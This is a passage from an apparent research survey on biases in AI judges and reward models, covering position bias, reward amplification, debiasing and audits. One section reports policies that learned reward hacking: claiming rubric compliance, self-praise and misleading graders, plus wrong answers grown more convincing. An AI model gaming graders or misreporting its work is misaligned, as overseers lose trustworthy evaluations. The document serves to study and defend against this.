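The direction of the bias depended mostly on the judge rather than the dataset, although Gemma-3-12B favoured the last option on the summaries and the first on Vicuna-Bench. The order of the criteria had a statistically significant effect on scores for 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rated how engaging a story was about half a point above its average when that criterion came first and a quarter of a point below when it came fourth. A judge can be nearly unaffected by one kind of ordering but not the other, as GPT-OSS-120B was.

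Neither changing the temperature nor adding more reasoning eliminated the judges' bias towards particular score options. Telling the judge to ignore the order had no effect on the bias, and writing the options as prose made it 21% stronger. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale weakened it by about a third. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest on scales with three or five options and stronger on scales with two or nine.

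The last column of the table covers the three datasets with four competing answers per prompt. It compares each judge's top answer from ten runs in the usual order with its top answer when the scores from all ten orders are averaged. Ties may explain part of the difference. A judge given the same prompt ten times with no randomness returns nearly the same whole number each time, so two answers may tie at 4 in the usual order but average 4.1 and 3.8 across the ten orders. This would help explain why even GPT-OSS-120B, with almost no lean, changed its top answer so often. Xu and colleagues attribute those changes to variation on individual items.

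The changes that are not ties matter for training because they show that rubric order does not shift all scores equally. An equal shift would leave the ranking unchanged and, like any constant, would cancel out of the training update. If a rubric order that stays fixed throughout training raises the scores of some kinds of answer more than others, those answers gain every time and the policy can learn to write them. Shuffling the rubric for each call would turn much of this systematic error into noise. Xu and colleagues did not train a model, so nobody yet knows how large the effect on a policy would be.

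Averaging over orders improved the judges' agreement with people mainly when the judge had a strong bias. Ten balanced orders beat ten readings of the usual order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never did detectably worse. Randomly chosen orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Reading the same order ten times gave only 8%, so the benefit came from varying the order.

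Graders used in training often have a simpler format than this. Wang and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) both use a single call that returns a yes or no for every criterion. This format has no list of score options, but it still has a list of criteria. Xu and colleagues tested the order of criteria only with scores from 1 to 5.

### Cues that move the reward but not the verdict

A cue can affect training without changing a verdict, because developers often use a judge's probabilities as the score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) shows why this is attractive. The average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, picked the better answer more accurately than the judge's most likely score in 92 of 120 cases, partly because the most likely scores often tie. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, they tied on 35% of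 the pairs in one test.

Liu and colleagues used the weighted average as a training reward for the same reason. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 7 with probability 0.60 and an 8 with probability 0.40. If a cue changes the probabilities to 0.52 and 0.48, the most likely score is still 7, but the reward rises from 7.40 to 7.48.

GRPO can greatly magnify a change this small. Suppose eight answers would all score 7.40, but one contains the cue, which adds 0.08. That answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.6. It would be the same if the cue added 0.8, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and here the cue causes all the variation. Real answers also differ in quality, which reduces the cue's effect, so it matters most on prompts where the judge would otherwise give the answers similar scores.

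Lukassen and colleagues measured such hidden shifts in typed decision models. In the tests of position, claimed majorities, fake citations and emotional tone, the median model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts. Chance explains very little of this, because repeating the same prompt moved the median model's probability by only 0.003, but Solar Decide's probabilities moved by about 0.10 on repetition. The researchers warn against using these probabilities as training rewards without considering such shifts.

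A policy can normally produce only two of these four cues, the citations and the tone. The typed decision models penalize both, so training on their probabilities would teach a policy to avoid both cues. Avoiding invented sources is desirable, but if the judges also penalize real sources, a policy would learn to leave those out too.

### Training judges to agree across orders

Developers can also train the judge itself to ignore the order of the answers. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models as judges on 22,000 pairs of synthetic answers, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. In one version, the judge saw every pair in both orders and earned a reward only if it chose the better answer both times. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions.

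| Judge | Verdict changed after swap | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1% | 30.2% |
| Trained on one order per pair | 36.7% | 38.3% |
| Trained on both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% |
| Trained on both orders, reward only if both correct | 28.7% | 43.9% |
| Trained to score each answer alone | 9.4% (ties) | 53.8% |

Just showing the judge both orders made almost no difference here, although it helped on JudgeBench, another set of hard questions. The stricter reward cut verdict changes by about eight points. The judge that scored each answer separately did best because there was no candidate order to affect it, though it sometimes gave both answers the same score. Size also helped, and a 70-billion-parameter judge trained on both orders changed its verdict on 21.9% of pairs.

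Later work has extended this approach. *MJ1* (2026) uses a similar reward for judges that assess images as well as text, and *ConsistRM* (2026) reports that a self-training method improved consistency by 1.4 to 5.3 points. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), judges became steadily more consistent as they trained on more data.

Specialized evaluators still need safeguards against order effects. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that an existing reward model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% on a test of instruction following with the answers in their original order and 29.6% with every pair reversed. The paper's own evaluator was much more stable, but the training procedure still randomizes the order when it collects rewards for a policy.

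Consistency training reduces b, which makes rewards less noisy and lets small differences in quality count for more, but it does not automatically reduce c. A judge that always favors self-praise will choose the self-praising answer in both orders, so it will look perfectly consistent. Rewarding correct verdicts can correct this only if some training pairs contain such praise in the worse answer.

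### Policies that learned to rate themselves

There is now direct evidence that policies learn to write anchors into their answers. Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer science questions, with Qwen3-32B grading the answers against a rubric. Before reinforcement learning, one model imitated complete answers written by a larger model that had seen the rubric. Another wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next token.

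After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers searched the models' answers for mentions of the rubric and for statements about the answer's own correctness, structure or length. The search flagged 75.2% of answers from the model that had imitated complete answers and 1.7% from the other model. One task was to derive a physics formula. The first model described a derivation without giving it, stated that its answer met the criteria, and received full marks. The other model wrote out the formulas and received 0.648.

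The same judge then regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone. The first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so a flagged answer lost about 0.57 on average. The second model's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this small drop is not very informative because hardly any of its answers were flagged and regraded. The size of the first model's drop is also uncertain. When GPT-4o-mini graded every answer and had to quote supporting text, the two methods' reported scores on the science questions were much closer, at 0.682 and 0.735 for the 3-billion-parameter models. The judge, the stage of training or both may account for the difference.

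The claims probably started in the imitated answers. The larger model was told to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, but some of its answers may have claimed compliance anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small model copied this habit and that reinforcement learning then strengthened it. This fits the p(1 − p) rule, under which a cue must already appear in some answers before rewards can make it more common. But in a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score, the policy learned a different shortcut, writing outlines that earned credit without the required content.

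Liu and colleagues found inflated self-assessments in policies trained on other judges. A Llama-3.1-8B policy learned to combine them with refusals and text that misled the judge about the task, and did so in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected. Its scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, as one would expect of a cue that starts out rare. Since the tricks appeared together, the experiment does not show how much the self-assessments contributed to the higher scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites another case in which He and colleagues saw models write long self-evaluations that fooled rubric graders. The published examples are claims in words rather than numerical scores like those planted in the prior-score experiments.

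Regularly grading the policy's answers with a second, stronger judge can reveal such learning. *Rubric Dropout* does this every 20 training steps with a judge from a different model family and tracks how far the training judge overrates the policy. The check works only if the second judge is not swayed by the cue. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, also gave the misleading answers high scores, and adding rules against them to its prompt did not help.

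The answer itself can also act as an anchor. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers without a reference solution, and train on the verdicts. The 4-billion-parameter model's judge accepted 72% of its answers at first and 94% after training, while only about 20% were correct throughout. The wrong answers had become more convincing. Padding does not explain the change, because the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than before. Judges from other companies also accepted more of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the acceptance rate did not inflate.

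How often the judge accepted wrong answers depended mainly on whether it first committed to a solution of its own. It accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the solution and check the answer against it, but only 1.2% when it had to state its own solution before using the answer, even though the answer was visible throughout. Zhou deliberately kept the models from reasoning at length, which lowered their accuracy and left many wrong answers to exploit. With normal reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model started at 84% accuracy, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was about 9 percentage points instead of 74.

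## Which safeguards remove these effects

A team that runs an AI judge can remove an unwanted influence from what the judge reads, balance it across repeated judgments, correct for it afterwards, or tell the judge to ignore it. Which of these works depends largely on whether the influence comes from the layout or from the answer itself. The team controls the layout, so it can change the order in which answers appear, but a boast or a bold heading is part of the answer and stays with it in any order.

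### Removing the influence from the context

Deleting a prior score, or starting a fresh context for every item, removes the information that would influence the judge. OpenAI researchers needed this remedy in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), where they used a language model to grade whether ChatGPT's answers to users with different names reflected a harmful stereotype. At first, they told the grader which answer had gone to which group. It marked almost any difference as harmful, and often marked the same answers as harmful when the researchers swapped the group labels.

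Several rewordings of the prompt did not help. The researchers then hid the group labels, replaced users' names in the answers with a placeholder, and asked the grader to work out which answer would stereotypically go to whom. This reduced the false alarms, but the new prompt also changed the question, so hiding the labels may not explain the whole reduction.

A team can delete only information the judge does not need, and a real earlier verdict may be evidence. Before deleting such verdicts, the team should compare the judge's accuracy with and without them, using a set that includes wrong verdicts.

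### Balancing the order

With a position bias b of 0.4, a candidate that should win 45% of its comparisons wins about 55% from first place and 35% from second, which averages to about 45%. If position has no effect but the candidate's text contains a cue that adds the same 0.4, such as a sentence of self-praise, the candidate wins about 55% from either position, and reordering the answers doesn't lower that rate.

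| Method | Judge calls per pair | Score with position bias of 0.4 | Score with a cue worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate always first | 1 | 55% | 55% |
| Random order | 1 | 45% | 55% |
| Both orders, verdicts averaged | 2 | 45% | 55% |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie worth half a win | 2 | 45% | 55% |
| Both orders, disagreements discarded | 2 | 40% | 60% |

Averaging two verdicts gives the same score as counting a disagreement as a tie, since a win and a loss average to a half. Discarding disagreements gives a different score. If chance affects the two verdicts independently, it removes about half the pairs in this example, and the remaining pairs exaggerate every gap, including the one the cue created.

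Judging each question once in random order takes half as many calls as judging it in both orders. The score is right on average, but each verdict still depends on which order was drawn, so this method suits a benchmark with hundreds of questions better than a single choice between two answers. With a fixed budget, a benchmark can use random order to cover twice as many questions with almost no loss of precision. In the example, judging 400 questions once each in random order gives a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 2.4 for judging 200 questions in both orders.

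Recording a judge's contradictory verdicts as ties does more harm when the task requires a winner. *Judging the Judges* tested this method on five models from 2024 and 2025. On MT-Bench, where people also call some pairs ties, it raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs where one answer is always better, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The study counted every LLMBar tie as an error, and giving each tie half a point would have removed much of that loss. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench pairs. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores reduced this to 12.5%, because the judge contradicted itself less often.

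When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, its probabilities can still indicate which answer it favors. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when the answer comes first and a 30% chance when it comes second. The verdicts are one win and one loss, but the probabilities average 60%, so the answer wins. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 66%, and this removes the position bias exactly if the bias adds a constant b to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first.

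Wang and colleagues compared two ways of combining a judge's results from both presentation orders on RewardBench, counting a tie as half a point. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.7% when they combined its verdicts from each order, and 73.1% when they averaged its probabilities before choosing a winner. GPT-4o rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%. Forcing a winner raised the squared error of Llama's judgments from 0.240 to 0.265, while keeping the average as a number gave the same accuracy with an error of 0.222. Averaging requires access to the judge's probabilities, which most of the providers in the study by Norman and colleagues do not expose.

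Tests on real judges confirm that cues survive these safeguards. *Judging the Judges* also compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that produces headings and bullet points. Four judges chose markdown more often than plain prose by 40 to 76 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 10. Asking in both orders changed these gaps by no more than 6 points. The judges may prefer markdown partly because it is easier to read, but two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges.

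### Why verdicts alone cannot separate taste from quality

Once a team suspects that its judge likes elaborate answers, the natural step is to estimate how much and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved in July 2026 that comparisons alone cannot supply the estimate. They used the Bradley-Terry model with two extra terms. When the judge sees answer i first and answer j second,

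log-odds of preferring i = θ_i − θ_j + c(x_i − x_j) + b

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, c is the weight the judge gives to elaboration, and b is the bonus for being shown first.

Suppose that, averaged over both orders, the judge prefers an elaborate answer to a plain one by 0.4. The answers may be equally good and the judge's bias toward elaboration, c, may be 0.4, or the elaborate answer may be better by 0.4 and c may be zero. Judging more answers can't show which is true, because adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every prediction the same. The quality gap between an elaborate and a plain answer grows by δ while the bias shrinks by δ, and comparisons between two elaborate or two plain answers don't change. Position bias can be separated from quality because the same pair can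 appear in both orders.

The proof concerns the model, but Xu and colleagues also tested its result on 48 sets of real verdicts. When they changed c and refitted everything else, the log-likelihood stayed the same to four decimal places. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

Software will still print an estimate, because the usual Bayesian version of the model assumes in advance that quality has nothing to do with elaboration. Apart from some shrinkage towards zero, the estimate is

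c ≈ Cov(φ, x) / Var(x)

where φ is an answer's apparent quality, θ + cx. For a yes-or-no feature, this is the average apparent quality of the elaborate answers minus that of the plain ones. The method therefore counts the whole advantage of elaborate answers as bias.

That is right only when the elaboration adds no content, as in a test by Xu and colleagues. Each set had 30 answers made from true and false statements, and exactly five answers were fully correct. The researchers added contentless elaboration independently of answer quality. The table shows how many of the five correct answers the rankings put in the top five.

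| Judge | Estimated taste c | Found without correction | Found with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 1.45 | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1.00 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Phi-4 | 0.34 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 to 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
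| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −0.98 | 12% | 8% |

Only the gains for Llama and Qwen, which judged ten sets each, are statistically significant on their own. The seven judges at 100% could not improve on this test, so their results don't rule out a bias toward elaborate answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the seven, had a c of 0.46, which, taken at face value, means it would choose the elaborate one of two equally good answers 61% of the time. Asking in both orders and taking the majority did not help the biased judges, which found 61% of the correct answers with or without it.

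On real summaries from SummEval, where people rated longer summaries higher, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that were found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, correcting for a feature began to do harm once its correlation with quality passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

### What labels and rewritten answers add

Trusted labels can show whether a correction helps. Xu and colleagues apply their correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten labels, the rule made 6,000 decisions on 60 sets of answers and never applied the correction where it would have done harm. That result is still compatible with failures on up to 6% of sets.

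However, the rule is conservative. With ten labels, it turned on the correction for only 34% of the sets where the correction would have helped, and with 40 labels, for 59%. With 40 labels, the share of correct answers found rose from 61% to 76%, compared with 85% if the correction had always been on. Forty labels from a strong AI judge cost about 14 cents, ten times as much as the cheap judge's whole evaluation, but they can be reused. The labels also reflect the strong judge's own preferences, so human labels are safer when nobody has tested that judge.

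With more labels, a team can correct for many features at once. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses multicalibration, which adjusts a judge's probabilities until they match the real outcomes within many overlapping groups, such as answers from the judge's own model family. The guarantee covers groups whose errors show up in the data representation the method uses, so a bias that does not show up there can remain.

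A designed comparison set needs no labels. The team writes a plain and an elaborate version of each piece of content, and the judge compares the two in both orders. Both versions have the same quality, so θ cancels, and averaging over the two orders removes the position bias, leaving only c. If the judge picks the elaborate version 60% of the time, c is about 0.4. Xu and colleagues measured how much the log-likelihood changed when c moved by up to 1 from its best value. With 40 pieces of content, it changed by 172.7, but it changed by zero when the analysis treated the two versions of each piece as unrelated answers.

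This works only if the rewriting doesn't change quality. The added clauses had no content, but if a team's rewriter added explanations that readers find useful, the team would mistake a real improvement for bias.

### Telling the judge to ignore it

Instructions are the easiest safeguard to add and the least predictable. Warnings and step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results against planted scores, and the typed decision models favored one position even when instructed to disregard order. In *Judging the Judges*, reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. But Wang and colleagues found that writing an explanation first made severe position bias more common in the older models they tested.

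A new instruction can also change verdicts unrelated to the bias. Yagubyan gave judges two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, one with step-by-step instructions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. After a team adds a warning, results for the old prompt therefore no longer describe the judge.

### Panels of judges

Several judges can cancel one another's errors if the errors differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences from MNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the standard. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

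n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors (unrelated to the φ above). With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

| Test | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Prediction for independent errors |
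|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (a similar test) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different companies. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and that of judges with independent errors. The one exception was an unstable method that closed more of the gap on one test but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

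Some of these shared errors may be disagreements about the labels, because people often disagree on these sentence pairs and the models called far more of them contradictions than people did. But the correlation was just as high on RewardBench, where the labels are clearer. The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to panels, since a team needs labels to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by about 4.5 points on average.

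How well a panel of judges corrects position bias depends on whether its members favour different positions. On RewardBench, all nine judges favoured the first answer, so a vote among them keeps that bias. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that judges with opposite biases help a statistical model to estimate both biases, and they recommend a small panel of such judges over a larger, uniform one. If position bias is the only concern, it is simpler to show a single judge the answers in both orders.

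A panel is more useful against differences in strictness. *CyclicJudge* (2026) points out that grading more items does not remove a lenient judge's error, because the judge stays lenient throughout. It rotates the judges across items to approximate the panel's average at lower cost, though that average may itself be wrong. Letting the judges' prompts and rating scales differ, as well as the models, also seems to help. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of three different models had less bias this way.

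### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

Asking the same judge repeatedly produces the least independent kind of panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested majority votes over repeated verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar. A single verdict was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5%, and a majority of five 48.2%. The errors of repeated verdicts from the Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

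High repeatability is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound. A judge that always picked the first answer would repeat every verdict perfectly, because repeating a prompt doesn't change the position bias. Norman and colleagues found both high repeatability and strong position bias in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat reliability of 0.988, yet one position won 62.5% of the time. Lowering a model's randomness makes its verdicts more repeatable but doesn't change the bias b.

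Agreement with people is better evidence, but the figure depends on how a team calculates it. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench have a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. But if a third of verdicts would match by chance, as they assume, 85% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78, so chance cannot explain the whole gap. Their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the rest. A report should state how it treats ties before it gives either number.

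### An audit

The following steps test one influence at a time on the judge, prompt and software that a team will actually use.

1. **Fix the content and record the setup.** Save the answers, the prompt, the model version, the date, and the rule for unreadable replies. Yang and colleagues could not interpret their own experiment with debating judges, because the software had counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and kept no record of how often.
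2. **Vary one influence.** Exchange the answers, or add a label, and change nothing else. For a cue, the comparison prompt should be identical except that the cue is missing, as in the replays by Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*.
3. **Repeat the unchanged prompt.** Subtract the verdicts that change anyway. Three repeats are probably enough, since *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that six moved the estimate of chance changes by at most 0.4 percentage points. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) shows why this matters. Changes to the judge's instructions on Arena-Hard altered many outcomes, but most were moves into or out of a tie, and the typical excess of true reversals was only 2 to 3 points.
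4. **Put the cue on the better answer and on the worse one.** *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) does this by exchanging labels such as "human" and "LLM" between two answers and counting the verdicts that change.
5. **Include close cases and report them separately.** They should be different answers of similar quality. *Judging the Judges* found almost no position bias, but it tested identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could hide a lean by calling a tie. Clear cases belong in the audit too. Huang and Zhang found effects several times larger near a model's point of indecision, yet cases on which the model was certain still made up about half of the largest effects.
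6. **Report counts and overall accuracy.** In *Grounded but Not Immune*, one judge changed 77% of its correct verdicts on a small dataset, which was 36 of 47 items. Another judge's overall accuracy fell from 76.3% to 47.0% when the cue always pointed the wrong way, which is easier to act on than a flip rate.
7. **Test monitors on their own live outputs.** Stored examples can miss the leniency that a model shows towards actions it has just taken, so the audit should include actions that the monitored agent produced in the same conversation format as in use.

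Suppose a team wants to know whether a "previous winner" tag affects its pairwise judge. It has 100 pairs of answers that are close in quality and 100 where one answer is clearly better, all with trusted labels. It puts the better answer first in half of each group.

| Run | Close pairs: changed from first run | Close pairs: correct | Clear pairs: changed from first run | Clear pairs: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
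| First run, no tag | | 60 | | 95 |
| Same prompt again | 12 | 60 | 2 | 95 |
| Tag on worse answer | 26 | 46 | 4 | 93 |
| Tag on better answer | 22 | 74 | 3 | 96 |

With the tag on the worse answer, the excess flip rate is 26 − 12 = 14 points on close pairs and 4 − 2 = 2 points on clear ones. Pooling all 200 pairs would give 8 points, which describes neither group. The 95% interval for the close pairs runs from roughly 3 to 25 points, so the tag has an effect, but its size is uncertain. The interval for the clear pairs includes zero.

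The number of correct verdicts is more informative because random changes in opposite directions cancel out. On close pairs, the judge is right 46 times when the tag is on the worse answer and 74 times when it is on the better one, a difference of 28 points. If the team had tested the tag only on better answers, it would have concluded that the tag makes the judge more accurate.

Asking in both orders would not help here, because the tag moves with the answer. The team should delete the tag and rerun the audit. If it wants to keep the tag because earlier winners usually deserved to win, it needs one more run with the real tags, both correct and incorrect, to see whether the judge gets more than 60 of the close pairs right.
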